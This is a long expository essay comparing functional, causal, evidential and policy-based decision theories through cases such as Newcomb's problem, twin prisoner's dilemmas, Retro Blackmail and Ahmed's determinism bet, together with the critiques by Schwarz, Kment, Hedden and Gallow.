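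The post suggests finding the arrows by checking which logical facts are independent given other facts, as statisticians do with ordinary variables. But the agent may already know the facts, and known facts show no correlations. She could return to an earlier state in which she was uncertain. One candidate is an early stage of a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. Alternatively, she could count two facts as dependent if their shortest proofs share material, which doesn't require her to set aside what she knows. A commenter objected that this detects only positive dependence, since having a proof of one fact can never make another harder to prove.

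These tests do not determine a unique graph either, because different graphs can fit the same correlations but imply different effects of interventions. According to the post, the rich structure of real graphs should settle most such cases, but the procedure still begins with an intuitive guess, which the agent revises if it fails the independence tests.

The proposal also conflicts with the self-locating credences that worked for CDT. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a thirder's credence in tails already takes the second waking into account. If she also treats one choice as settling both of her bets after tails, she counts that waking twice and accepts odds of 4 to 1. To prevent this, under the post's proposal she never updates her credences on observations. She may still update on logical arguments, so it matters whether she works out a sum in her head or reads the answer from a calculator.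 The post calls this boundary "arbitrary and ugly". The post improves on assuming the graph because it says what evidence would count for or against a logical arrow, but it does not yet give a definition that could replace the intuitions it starts from.

### Schwarz's objections and the performance standard

Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. After the editors rejected the paper, he published his criticisms, some of which concern what FDT recommends. Suppose a blackmailer who is very good at predicting people threatens to ruin an agent unless she pays him $1. FDT recommends refusing, because people whose decision function outputs refusal are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this recommendation is insane, since the agent is already being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be. He concedes that neither side can prove its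 verdict from neutral premises.

One defender replied that the agent might be only a hypothetical version of herself in the blackmailer's reasoning, and that her decision to pay or refuse determines whether she is real or hypothetical. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. If the blackmailer ran a detailed simulation, the agent would have an ordinary reason to doubt that she is real, but CDT can also account for that doubt.

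Schwarz's more important objection is to the claim that FDT agents do better than CDT agents. Among people who are already being blackmailed, those who follow CDT lose a dollar and those who follow FDT are ruined. FDT looks better only if we also count how often each kind of agent gets blackmailed. Schwarz accepts that someone designing an agent should count this, but he thinks a better test of a decision theory is how well it does in a wide range of problems, however they arose.

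He also argues that FDT can fail the designer's test. In his Procreation case, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, so FDT recommends having them.

Schwarz gives no figures, but suppose a happy life is worth 10, a miserable one 1 and never existing 0. Let r be the man's credence that his father's choice depended on FDT, and suppose that if it didn't, his father would still have had him. FDT then values having children at 1 and not having them at 10(1 − r), so it recommends having them if r is above 0.9. CDT recommends not having them, which gives him a life worth 10.

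A commenter objected that if every ancestor followed FDT and faced this problem, the story could have no beginning. If the connection is only probable, the commenter added, FDT still makes the man more likely to exist. Schwarz replied that he meant the probable version, and that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better. To say that they do, the commenter has to count people who were never born as having done badly. Among sons who exist, those who follow CDT are happier, and they owe their existence to their fathers' decision theory, not their own.

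Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. Schwarz asks what "depends" means here. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box. FDT does better than its rivals only if the word means subjunctive dependence, which is the notion in dispute.

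Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no formal definition of fairness. They describe a game in which someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while a CDT agent might win. They consider this unfair, and would compare her result with that of a CDT agent who faces a copy of himself. But they have no general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into the equivalent problem for another. Schwarz's objection therefore stands. FDT does well in the familiar problems, but those results are not a neutral test while the choice of problems relies on FDT's own idea of dependence.

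Schwarz also suggests that designers could get many of the same benefits by changing what an agent wants. A prisoner who cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own has reason to stay silent under CDT, and a proud victim who would rather be ruined than submit will deter blackmailers. Such changes would not make a CDT agent take one box in Newcomb's problem, and they do not help the selfish twins, because the twins' selfishness is part of how their case is defined.

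### Doing without counterlogicals

A ratifiability test requires no impossible suppositions. Deciding on an option and slipping when carrying it out are both ordinary events that might happen, and a deterministic program that already knows its output would have to allow for such slips. But under ratifiability, the agent can never treat the prediction as depending on her decision. The test recommends taking both boxes, defecting against a twin and avoiding Olympus, and it gives her no stable choice between Damascus and Aleppo unless she can randomize.

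Unlike FDT, policy-based CDT can recommend taking one box without having the agent suppose anything false about mathematics. Schwarz asks why defenders of FDT do not have her suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which is possible even if FDT never recommends A. Barnett's theory has her intervene on almost exactly this proposition. If the predictor examined her, he would have made a different prediction if her policy had been different, so she takes one box. She climbs Olympus for the same reason, provided that Death's forecast came from her policy. Soares and Levinstein claim that causal theories reject the climb, but note that Spohn's theory may be an exception.

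Yudkowsky and Soares considered and rejected a variant of FDT in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They argue that the predictor is predicting her actual function, so she would still have to imagine that function behaving differently. This argument does not work if the predictor learned about her by examining her, because he would have modelled whatever function she was running at the time. It does work if he never examined her and worked out on paper what FDT recommends. Her using a different function would not change his calculation, so she would have to suppose, counterlogically, that FDT recommends something else.

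Procreation shows the same difference. The son's policy had no effect on his father's, so policy-based CDT recommends a childless and happy life, unless the son copied his way of deciding from his father, in which case the policy node belongs further back. Policy-based CDT also avoids Schwarz's worry that the supposition covers every follower of FDT in history. But it still needs a rule for which alternative policy to suppose, since the many programs that take one box may behave differently elsewhere. And if two selfish agents have arrived at the same decision function with no common origin and no contact, policy-based CDT recommends that each defect, because neither agent's policy affects the other's.

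## Copies of an agent and what makes them dependent

Policy-based CDT and FDT both recommend taking one box when the predictor has examined the agent, but they can disagree about two agents who run the same program. For FDT, the agents' choices are dependent if both compute the same function. Policy-based CDT requires a physical cause linking one agent's policy to the other's act, so its verdict also depends on why the programs match.

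### Six theories and three problems

MacDermott and colleagues classify decision theories by how they calculate expected utility and whether they evaluate acts or policies. A theory can condition on the choice, intervene on it in a graph of physical causes, or intervene on it in a graph that treats logical dependence as a kind of causation. An "updateful" theory evaluates the act given what the agent has observed, while an updateless theory evaluates her whole policy and ignores what she has observed. CDT maximises E[U | do(D), O] and updateless CDT maximises E[U | do(π)], where D is the act, O the observation and π the policy. FDT also maximises E[U | do(π)], but uses a logical graph.

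| | Newcomb's problem | The same with transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In the transparent version, the predictor puts in the million if and only if he predicts that the agent would take only one box on seeing the million.

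Updateless CDT takes one box, because the agent's policy causes the prediction, but it defects against a twin. In the twin case the physical graph is

source code → agent's policy → agent's act

source code → twin's policy → twin's act,

and an intervention on the agent's policy does not affect the twin. Evaluating policies instead of acts makes no difference here, because each player chooses once and has nothing to observe first. FDT cooperates because its graph has an arrow from the agent's policy to the twin's.

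MacDermott and colleagues explain that one could measure the effects of a policy by assigning policies to agents at random and recording the results. They know of no such experiment for a logical intervention and call this FDT's "epistemic problem". They suggest updateless EDT as a probable substitute, since it needs only observed correlations and seems to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers consider badly defined, such as the smoking case. Barnett takes the smoking case more seriously and rejects evidential theories of policies because they recommend not smoking.

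Someone could run a physical experiment that affects both twins by editing the source code before either machine compiles it. MacDermott and colleagues place the code upstream of the agent's policy, so updateless CDT cannot intervene on it, whereas Barnett would say that the code is the policy.

### Two whiteboards

Barnett describes two ways in which two agents might come to run the same algorithm. In the first, a professor writes a precise decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two graduate students each build a machine that follows it. In the second, the professor writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the students produce the same algorithm without communicating.

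Barnett's policy node stands for the earliest physical thing that implements the agent's decision procedure, so if the students copied an algorithm, it is the writing on the whiteboard:

whiteboard → agent's act → payoff

whiteboard → twin's act → payoff.

If they worked separately, the professor's instruction does not implement any particular decision procedure. The agent's policy is then the design that one of the students produced:

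instruction → first design → agent's act → payoff

instruction → second design → twin's act → payoff.

Suppose the machines play the prisoner's dilemma with Lewis's payoffs. If the whiteboard counts as the policy, policy-based CDT recommends cooperating, because a policy of cooperating makes both machines cooperate and is worth $1,000,000, while a policy of defecting is worth $1,000. If the first design counts as the policy, the twin's act does not depend on it, so policy-based CDT recommends defecting, which is worth $1,000 more.

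FDT recommends cooperating in both scenarios, because the machines compute the same function in both. Ratifiability favours defecting in both, since defecting dominates.

| | Both students copy one algorithm | The students design separately |
|---|---|---|
| Causal ratifiability | Defect | Defect |
| Policy-based CDT | Cooperate | Defect |
| FDT | Cooperate | Cooperate |

Policy-based CDT therefore gives different advice to agents who may know the same things about each other's programs. Barnett assumes that the students never make mistakes, so students who copy the whiteboard cannot build machines with different algorithms, whereas students who choose their own theories could have chosen different ones. A defender of FDT can reply that this possibility is irrelevant once the agent knows that the programs match. A causal theorist still considers it relevant because it shows that changing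 one design would not change the other.

An agent who does not know how she was built can combine the two graphs. If r is her credence that both machines follow the same whiteboard, the advantage of cooperating is

r × $999,000 − (1 − r) × $1,000 = r × $1,000,000 − $1,000,

so she should cooperate if r is above 0.001. With these payoffs, policy-based CDT and FDT will rarely disagree in practice, since an agent who meets her double has good reason to suspect a common origin.

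The boundary between the scenarios is less clear than the examples suggest. Suppose the professor writes out the whole algorithm except for one line that affects whether the machine cooperates, and both students independently fill in the same line. The algorithm on the whiteboard no longer determines what the agent does, so by Barnett's definition her policy is now her own student's design, and she should defect. It seems odd that one missing line should reverse the advice when the finished machines are the same as before.

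### Retro Blackmail

The location of the policy also matters in the story about the researcher and the virus, from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). In their version, the virus would cost the researcher and the artificial agent $150 million each, and the agent can stop it by paying $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if he expects the agent to pay. He uses the agent's original code to predict whether the agent will first modify itself so that it never pays.

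Soares and Fallenstein designed Retro Blackmail to show that an agent following CDT cannot be relied on to repair its own decision theory. Suppose such an agent is about to be copied and to play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy, in which mutual cooperation is worth 2 to each player and mutual defection 1. Before the copying, the agent would modify itself to cooperate, because the copy would inherit the change. Afterwards, each copy treats the other as independent and sees no reason to change. CDT therefore recommends repairs only for problems that have not yet begun. Retro Blackmail begins with the agent's original code, so the running agent cannot repair itself in time.

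If the agent is certain that the copy in the researcher's reasoning will not modify itself, it expects the virus whatever it does. It would then lose $150 million with the modification and $100 million without it. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the agent would pay $49 million to avoid being modified.

Suppose the researcher predicts the agent correctly 99 per cent of the time, and that an unmodified agent would pay. If the agent supposes it has decided to leave itself alone, it expects to lose $99 million by doing so and $148.5 million by modifying itself. If it supposes it has decided to modify itself, it thinks the virus is unlikely, but it still expects to lose more by modifying itself ($1.5 million) than by leaving itself alone ($1 million). Leaving itself alone is therefore the only ratifiable choice. If the researcher never makes mistakes, modification is ratifiable too, because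 an agent that supposes it has chosen modification expects no virus, and so expects to lose nothing whichever it does.

Under FDT, the agent compares $1.5 million with $99 million and modifies itself. The researcher is reasoning about the same function, so a different output would change his prediction as well. Policy-based CDT gives the same figures if, as Barnett holds, the policy is the original code. (Agents following either theory might refuse to pay anyway, in which case they would not need the modification.)

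Soares and Fallenstein think that a causal theory of policies fails here, because they start their causal calculation when the agent comes into existence or later. Barnett finds it incoherent to suppose that the agent's decision will match its original code but deny that the decision influences that code. This charge is too strong, because a causal theorist can be sure that two things match without thinking that choosing one gives her control over the other. Two-boxers think of the prediction in Newcomb's problem this way. But Barnett is right that the example does not refute every causal theory of policies, since it leaves open whether a policy can exist before the agent who has it.

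### Dependency equilibria

Spohn tries to justify cooperation causally even when the players have no common program. Standard game theory implies that rational players who know how many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma they will play should defect in all of them. They would defect in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before it, and so on back to the first. In *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*, Spohn considers this a refutation of the underlying theory of rationality and thinks the mistake is already present when the game has only one round.

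He introduces a new kind of equilibrium, in which the players' acts may be correlated. Let p be a joint probability distribution over the acts of two players, Ann and Bob. It is a dependency equilibrium if every act a that Ann performs with positive probability satisfies

Σ p(b | a) · u(a, b) ≥ Σ p(b | a′) · u(a′, b) for every alternative a′,

where the sums run over Bob's acts b, and if the same holds for Bob. For acts with zero probability, Spohn uses the limit of a series of distributions in which every pair of acts has some probability.

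In a Nash equilibrium, the standard notion, the players' acts are independent. Robert Aumann's "correlated equilibrium" allows them to be correlated, but a player who considers switching acts still assumes that the switch would not affect what the other does. Both therefore allow only mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

Spohn's does not. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Each player cooperates half the time, and whatever one does, the other does the same with probability 0.75. Then

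cooperate: 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.5

defect: 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5,

so neither player would rather change. There is a similar equilibrium for every probability of cooperating x between 0 and 1, in which each player expects 1 + x. The best of these is certain cooperation, which gives each player 2.

The inequality uses p(b | a), the same conditional probability as EDT, and does not explain why the acts should be correlated. Spohn gives a causal explanation based on his distinction between decisions and acts. He suggests that each player's decision takes time, during which the two decisions can influence each other, although neither act influences the other. He thinks players should see their decisions as connected in this way even if they cannot communicate, because this is how each can maximise conditional expected utility. He admits that one could instead treat two prisoners in separate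 cells as fully isolated, and that both should then defect.

This argument seems to let the players choose their causal graph because it has a good result. The agent in the toxin puzzle can choose to decide before midnight, but Ann cannot make her decision influence Bob's by treating it as an influence. If they have met, or can read each other's intentions, a causal theorist can already account for the influence. The students who work separately have no such influence on each other's designs, so Spohn's causal argument does not apply to their machines, even though mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium.

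### A deterministic twin far away

A stronger case for cooperation uses two deterministic programs with identical inputs. Each is in a simulated room with a whiteboard and a pen, and the computers running them are light years apart. Each program can have $1,000,000 sent to the other or take $1,000 for itself, and each cares only about its own money. No signal could pass between them before both have chosen.

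Whatever one copy of the program writes on its whiteboard, the other copy writes too. If someone offered the first copy ten million dollars to make the two whiteboards differ, it could not earn the money. Some philosophers conclude that an agent can control what a distant twin does without causing it, and that a theory of rational choice should account for this control.

Suppose the first program assigns a 99 per cent probability to its twin defecting. Under CDT, the expected value of cooperating is then only $10,000, although a program that cooperates will get $1,000,000 because its twin cooperates too. There is no predictor here, so defenders of CDT cannot give their usual explanation that a predictor has rewarded irrationality. The argument also does not rely on the advantages of committing in advance, since it applies equally before and after the copying.

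A causal theorist can reply that writing on one whiteboard reveals what is on the other but does not determine it. The relation is symmetrical, so if this were control, the twin would control the first program too, and control usually runs in one direction. This reply preserves CDT, but the twins are not much like a smoker and her gene. A smoker with a large enough incentive could presumably abstain whatever her genes were, and so break the correlation, but no incentive could make the programs diverge. That is a good reason to take the match into account when choosing, though it does not settle whether to call the relation control. EDT recommends cooperating whether or not we call it that.

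If one program is a copy of the other, policy-based CDT also recommends cooperating, provided the policy is the program both came from. Suppose instead that two civilisations wrote the program independently, and that each twin knows the programs are identical. The whiteboards would still match and the ten million dollars would still be out of reach, so anyone persuaded by the first version has little reason to change her mind. But policy-based CDT now recommends defecting. The example favours FDT over policy-based CDT, at least if there is a clear answer to whether two machines compute the same function.

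### Which function a machine computes

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* denies that there is a real fact about whether a physical process implements a particular algorithm. The objection compares an ordinary calculator, which displays 7336 for 6288 + 1048, with one from a foreign country. The foreign calculator works the same way but shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not, so it displays −7336. If the minus sign means what it means to us, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and reverses the sign of the answer. If people in that country use the sign for positive numbers, both calculators simply add the numbers and write the answer differently.

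On this view, the physical facts do not favour either description, so which algorithm the machine is running depends on how its symbols are interpreted. Under FDT, an agent should cooperate with a machine that computes her function, but may have to defect against one that does not. FDT's advice would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

One reply is that the foreign calculator computes the same sum in either case and then adds a minus sign. If the sum had been different, both displays would have been different. We can represent this in FDT without deciding whether the two machines run the same algorithm as a whole, because FDT only requires that part of the second machine's calculation depends on the first machine's function. Yudkowsky and Soares need this flexibility anyway, since a predictor's model of an agent will usually be part of a larger program.

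Someone who thinks that what a system computes is entirely a matter of interpretation could ask why the inner part of the machine counts as adding. Barnett cites two answers to such questions, one from Gualtiero Piccinini and one from David Chalmers, who holds that a physical system implements a computation if its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. Under both accounts, not every physical system implements every computation, so the objection is too strong if it means that any interpretation is acceptable. But a system might still implement several computations at once, and FDT needs a way to choose between them if they imply different things about a twin.

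The objection also applies to Barnett's theory, which requires the policy to be a physical thing that implements the agent's decision procedure. Whether the writing on a whiteboard implements that procedure depends partly on how the students read it. The requirement is also supposed to prevent the initial state of the universe from counting as the agent's policy, and it can do this only if there are facts about which physical things implement which procedures.

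This problem is less serious here than it is for FDT. Once the agent has identified her policy with the writing on a particular whiteboard, the rest of her calculation uses ordinary causation. One could change the writing and see whether both machines behaved differently, without deciding what any of the symbols mean. Under FDT, the question of interpretation arises again for every predictor and copy whose behaviour might depend on hers.

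### Near copies

Most agents who resemble each other are not exact copies. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) discusses what FDT implies about two brothers, about the AI models Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and about an agent and an almost exact copy of her. In each case, the question is whether the second agent's function would have returned something else if the first agent's function had. Because the functions are different, this is a counterlogical about two mathematical facts, and the post expresses doubt that it could have an answer. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that a full specification of FDT requires a theory of algorithmic similarity.

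How much this matters depends on the payoffs. Let s be an agent's credence that the other player's choice depends on hers and would match it. Under Lewis's payoffs, the calculation for the whiteboards applies again, with s in place of r, and she should cooperate if s is above 0.001. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating is better by 1 if the choices are dependent and worse by 1 if they are not. The advantage is therefore

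s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1,

and she should cooperate only if s is above 0.5. FDT then has to say whether her brother is similar enough.

Records of past choices are not enough to establish that two agents' choices are logically dependent. Soares and Fallenstein recommend cooperating with an opponent who is guaranteed to match the agent's act 90 per cent of the time, since cooperating is then worth 1.8 and defecting 1.2. But two brothers who each independently defect 95 per cent of the time also make the same choice in about 90 per cent of cases (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). If one cooperates, the other still cooperates only 5 per cent of the time. Even if their choices were correlated, the correlation might come from a shared upbringing or gene, and FDT does not count that as a reason to cooperate.

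Observation can still rule out some criteria for who counts as the same agent. Critics of FDT have imagined a "genetic decision theory" on which identical twins count as one agent and should cooperate. The theory does well by its own standards, because it assumes that the twins will choose alike. But identical twins often choose differently, so a twin who followed the theory could cooperate while her sister defected. FDT's criterion is better because machines that compute the same function on the same input do give the same answer, if neither malfunctions. That defence does not extend to machines that compute similar functions.

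Suppose developers train two AI models from the same earlier network, and the later training affects how each model chooses. The earlier network is a physical cause of both models, but it does not fully settle either model's choice, so it is not their policy by Barnett's definition. Under policy-based CDT, each model should therefore defect, even if changing the earlier network would usually have changed both choices. A looser definition could include such partial causes, and developers could estimate their influence by repeating the training with a different starting network. But the lesion that makes people more likely to smoke is also a partial cause of their policies, and under a definition that included it, they should abstain.

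## Facts about the past that a choice entails

The laws of nature can connect an act to the past even if nobody has predicted the act or copied the agent. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Arif Ahmed describes a bet that depends on such a connection. An agent, Suzie, accepts soft determinism, the view that people choose freely although the past and the laws together determine what they will do. She must take one of two bets that Billy offers her on a proposition P, raising her hand to take bet 1 or lowering it to take bet 2. P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand.

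| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

If determinism holds, P is true exactly when she takes bet 2. She is therefore certain to lose $1 on bet 1 and certain to gain $1 on bet 2, and EDT recommends bet 2. But Suzie cannot affect the remote past, so under CDT her credence p in P is the same for both acts:

U(bet 1) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(bet 2) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10.

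Bet 1 is better by $9 whatever p is, so CDT recommends the certain loss.

This calculation gives weight to winning $10 and to losing $10, neither of which can happen if determinism is true. To imagine either outcome, Suzie has to suppose that she chooses differently in a world with the same past as ours. Something in that world must break our laws shortly before she moves her hand, which Lewis called a small miracle. Ahmed therefore redescribes bet 1 as a bet against the laws of nature, which pays $10 if they fail in the next few minutes and loses $1 if they hold. Suzie is certain that they will hold, and a bookmaker who knew this could win a dollar from her every time she took the bet.

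### Ratifiability and the date of the bet

Ratifiability does not help, because only bet 1, the losing bet, is ratifiable. If Suzie supposes that she takes bet 1, P is false, so bet 1 loses her $1 and bet 2 would lose her $10. If she supposes that she takes bet 2, P is true, so bet 2 gains her $1 but bet 1 would gain her $10. Deliberating in small steps leads her to the same choice. At every stage she expects bet 1 to do $9 better than bet 2, so her credence that she will take it rises towards 1 and her credence in P falls towards 0. She ends up preferring a bet on which she expects to lose a dollar. Graded ratifiability also ranks bet 1 higher, with a score of 9 against −9 for bet 2.

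Jeffrey's original test gives the opposite answer, because P concerns the movement of Suzie's hand rather than her decision. If she decided on bet 2 but her hand went up by accident, the remote past would have determined the accident too, and P would be false. Whichever decision she supposes she has made, raising her hand is worth −$1 and lowering it is worth $1, so only bet 2 passes. Jeffrey's test succeeds here only because it uses EDT's probabilities, which is also why it gave the answer Jeffrey rejected in van Fraassen's case.

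Policy-based CDT recommends bet 1, because the remote past came before anything that could count as Suzie's policy. Intervening on the policy changes what she does but not the state of the world in 10 million BC. The simulation argument doesn't apply, because P can be true without anyone having simulated her.

The recommendation depends, however, on the date that P is about. In Ahmed's first sketch of the case, P concerns the state of the world yesterday, when Suzie's policy was presumably already in place. If she had a policy of taking bet 2, yesterday's world would have contained a brain that was going to lower her hand, and P would be true. Policy-based CDT then values bet 2 at $1 and bet 1 at −$1, and recommends bet 2. Moving the date back to 10 million BC reverses the recommendation, although under determinism both versions of P are true in the same circumstances and the bets pay the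 same amounts. The theory can explain the difference, because her policy is a cause of yesterday's state and not of the earlier one. But it is hard to see why Suzie should care about the date when she is certain of the result either way.

### Whether Suzie has a real decision

A defender of CDT might say that the table misrepresents Suzie's options. Given determinism, she can only lose $1 on bet 1 and only gain $1 on bet 2, so the table should have a single column, and CDT would then recommend bet 2. Ahmed replies that CDT requires the outcomes this table omits, because it evaluates each act by what would happen if she did it. Before she chooses, she has some credence that P is true and that she would win $10 by taking bet 1. Leaving these outcomes out means giving up the standard theory.

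In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment discusses Joyce's 2016 defence of bet 1 for a variant in which the agent is highly confident, but not certain, that determinism is true. If it is true, only one act is compatible with the past and the laws, and Joyce thinks that the agent then does not really face a choice. She should therefore deliberate as though determinism were false, and on that assumption bet 1 is better by $9.

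Kment doubts that determinism rules out real choice, because the past could determine an act by determining that the agent genuinely decides on it. He also describes an agent who is nearly certain of determinism and can bet for or against it. Betting on determinism pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and pays $1 if it is false. If she considered only the possibility that determinism is false, she would bet against it, risking $1,000,000 to win $1. This seems a decisive objection to ignoring determinism while deliberating, although Joyce might not extend his reasoning to this case.

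Ahmed adds that if decision theory did not cover determined choices, evidence for determinism would be evidence that the theory does not apply to people. He thinks the problem would remain even if the laws involved chance. Suppose that under these laws some fact about the past, Q, is 20 per cent likely given bet 1 and 80 per cent likely given bet 2. Bet 1 pays $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false, while bet 2 pays $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. Suzie then loses $0.20 on average with bet 1 and gains $0.20 with bet 2, but CDT recommends bet 1. This version is less persuasive, because it has the structure of Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, and two-boxers already accept lower average winnings there.

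A causal theorist could also accept CDT's recommendation of bet 1 in the original case, and say that if P is false, bet 1 at least saves Suzie from losing $10. Ahmed reports that nobody he asked did this. The causal theorists preferred bet 2 and denied that CDT recommends bet 1. Their reluctance makes sense, because a two-boxer who faces a fallible predictor has some chance of leaving with $1,001,000, but Suzie cannot win her $10 unless a law of nature fails.

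### Holding fixed the past or the laws

Other causal theorists change what Suzie holds fixed when she imagines each act. As Schwarz explains in *Decision-making under determinism*, Suzie controls neither the past nor the laws, so it seems she should hold both fixed. But together they entail what she will do, so she cannot hold both fixed and still consider different acts.

Lewis held the past fixed and allowed a small miracle. Cian Dorr argues instead that the laws would have held and the past would have been slightly different. On this account, P would be false if Suzie took bet 1 and true if she took bet 2. Schwarz notes that a counterfactual version of CDT then gives the recommendation Ahmed prefers. Ahmed objects to relying on a non-causal relation, since nobody thinks that Suzie's hand affects the remote past.

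*Counterfactual Decision Theory* (Hedden 2023) accepts that the relation is not causal and argues that decision theory should use it anyway. In Hedden's view, an agent should ask what would happen if she acted, not what her act would cause. The two questions can have different answers even without determinism. If a window is going to break whether or not she throws a stone at it, the stone might cause the break, but that gives her no reason to throw it. Under determinism, if she had chosen differently, either the past or the laws would have been different, although her choice could not have caused the difference. Hedden concludes that counterfactual decision theory is distinct from CDT and better than it.

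Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, replies that the founders of CDT held counterfactual theories. Stalnaker, Gibbard, Harper, Lewis, Sobel and Joyce all state or interpret their formulas in terms of what would happen if the agent acted, and Skyrms accepts a formulation of this kind. None of their theories recommends throwing the stone. Gallow seems right about the history, but which theory is called CDT does not determine what Suzie should do.

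Hedden's version of the agent's bet, as Gallow reads it, keeps the payoffs but replaces P with the proposition that the initial state of the universe and the laws, whatever they are, entail that she takes bet 2. Ahmed's P refers to our actual laws even when she imagines a world that breaks them. In Hedden's version, she has to ask what the laws would be in the imagined world. Hedden thinks they would still be deterministic, with an exception written in for the miracle, so bet 2 would pay $1 whatever she actually does. Gallow answers that Lewis counts only regularities as laws, and a statement of what happened in one place at one time is not a regularity, so the laws of the imagined world would leave her act open and the proposition would be false there.

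| | What it would pay if she actually takes bet 2 | What it would pay if she actually takes bet 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −$1 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

These payoffs, which follow from Gallow's reading of Lewis, remove the dominance argument but do not clearly favour bet 2. If x is Suzie's credence that she will take bet 2, then bet 2 is worth 11x − 10 and bet 1 is worth −1, so she should take bet 2 only if x is above 9/11, or about 0.82. Both bets are now ratifiable, and graded ratifiability favours bet 1, the losing bet, by 9 to 2.

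Kment shows that Dorr's approach has a similar problem. Suppose the proposition is that yesterday's actual state, combined with whatever laws hold, necessitates that she lowers her hand. If the laws stay fixed when she imagines a different act, the proposition's truth value also stays fixed, and bet 1 dominates again. A counterfactual theory therefore recommends a sure loss on Ahmed's wording if it always holds the past fixed, and on Kment's if it always holds the laws fixed.

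Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, tries to preserve both the intuition that no law would have failed and the intuition that the initial conditions would have been the same. Schwarz is not convinced, and explains why in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. On McNamara's account in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, what an agent holds fixed depends on the context. According to Gallow, McNamara thinks that neither the past nor the laws need to stay fixed in decisions like Suzie's, so Suzie would win $1 with bet 2 and lose $1 with bet 1.

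In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Alexander Sandgren and Timothy Williamson propose that an agent should disregard an outcome if she is certain that her act could lead to it only by breaking a law. In Suzie's case, the only remaining outcomes are a $1 loss for bet 1 and a $1 gain for bet 2. For related problems about the laws themselves, they suggest using impossible worlds or rewording the problem.

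Kment gives a case that their proposal does not cover. Yesterday someone tossed a coin that had a 0.4 chance of landing heads. The agent wins $1 by raising her hand if P is true or the coin landed heads, and by lowering it if P is true and the coin landed tails. Each act could win or lose without breaking a law, so the proposal disregards nothing and recommends raising her hand. But P is false whenever she raises it, so she wins only on heads, with probability 0.4. If she lowers it, she wins on tails, with probability 0.6.

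### Kment's combination of CDT and EDT

Kment begins with a principle called Fixity. If an agent is certain of a fact that her decision does not causally affect, she must remain certain of it when she supposes that she performs any given act. Suzie may not know whether P is true, but she is certain that the laws make P true if she lowers her hand and false if she raises it. Her choice does not causally affect this fact about the laws, so Fixity requires her to suppose that P is false when she considers bet 1 and true when she considers bet 2.

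Kment then defines the "real value" of an act as the value of the outcome in all the possible worlds where she does it and every unaffected fact is as it actually is. If determinism is true, an act she does not perform has no real value, because no possible world fits that description. She can still ask what its real value would be if it had one. Write ◇A for the proposition that A is compatible with all the unaffected facts. Then

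U(A) = E[real value of A | ◇A].

Given determinism, taking bet 1 is compatible with the past and the laws only if she actually takes it. In that case P is false, so bet 1 is worth −$1. By the same reasoning, bet 2 is worth $1.

This rule combines EDT and CDT. Let D be the proposition that the unaffected facts settle whether she does A. Write V for the evidential value of an act and U_C for its causal value. Kment proves that

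U(A) = P(D | ◇A) · V(A | D) + P(not D | ◇A) · U_C(A | not D).

An agent who is certain of determinism follows EDT, and one who is certain that the past leaves her choice open follows CDT.

The theory's answer to Newcomb's problem therefore depends on the agent's credence that the past settles her choice. Suppose the predictor is 99 per cent reliable and the agent starts with even credences about her choice and about the box. If she is certain that the past settles her choice, one box is worth $990,000 and two are worth $11,000. If she is certain that it does not, they are worth $500,000 and $501,000. If her credence that the past settles her choice is d, and her other credences are the same either way, the weight on EDT is d/(2 − d). One box is better when this weight exceeds 1/980, which happens when d is above 2/981, or about 0.002. The theory therefore recommends two boxes only if she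 is at least about 99.8 per cent confident that her choice is undetermined, and very few people are that confident.

Kment defends this result by restricting the dominance principle. An agent may use it only if each state has the same probability whichever act she assumes is compatible with the unaffected facts. In Suzie's case, P has probability 0 on one assumption and 1 on the other, so bet 1's advantage in both columns does not count in its favour.

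The gene that causes both smoking and cancer creates a bigger problem. If the agent is certain of determinism, Kment's rule gives smoking and abstaining their evidential values, −7 and −2, so she should abstain unless the tickle defence applies. Under determinism, this theory therefore does not draw the distinction Nozick asked for between the gene case and Newcomb's problem.

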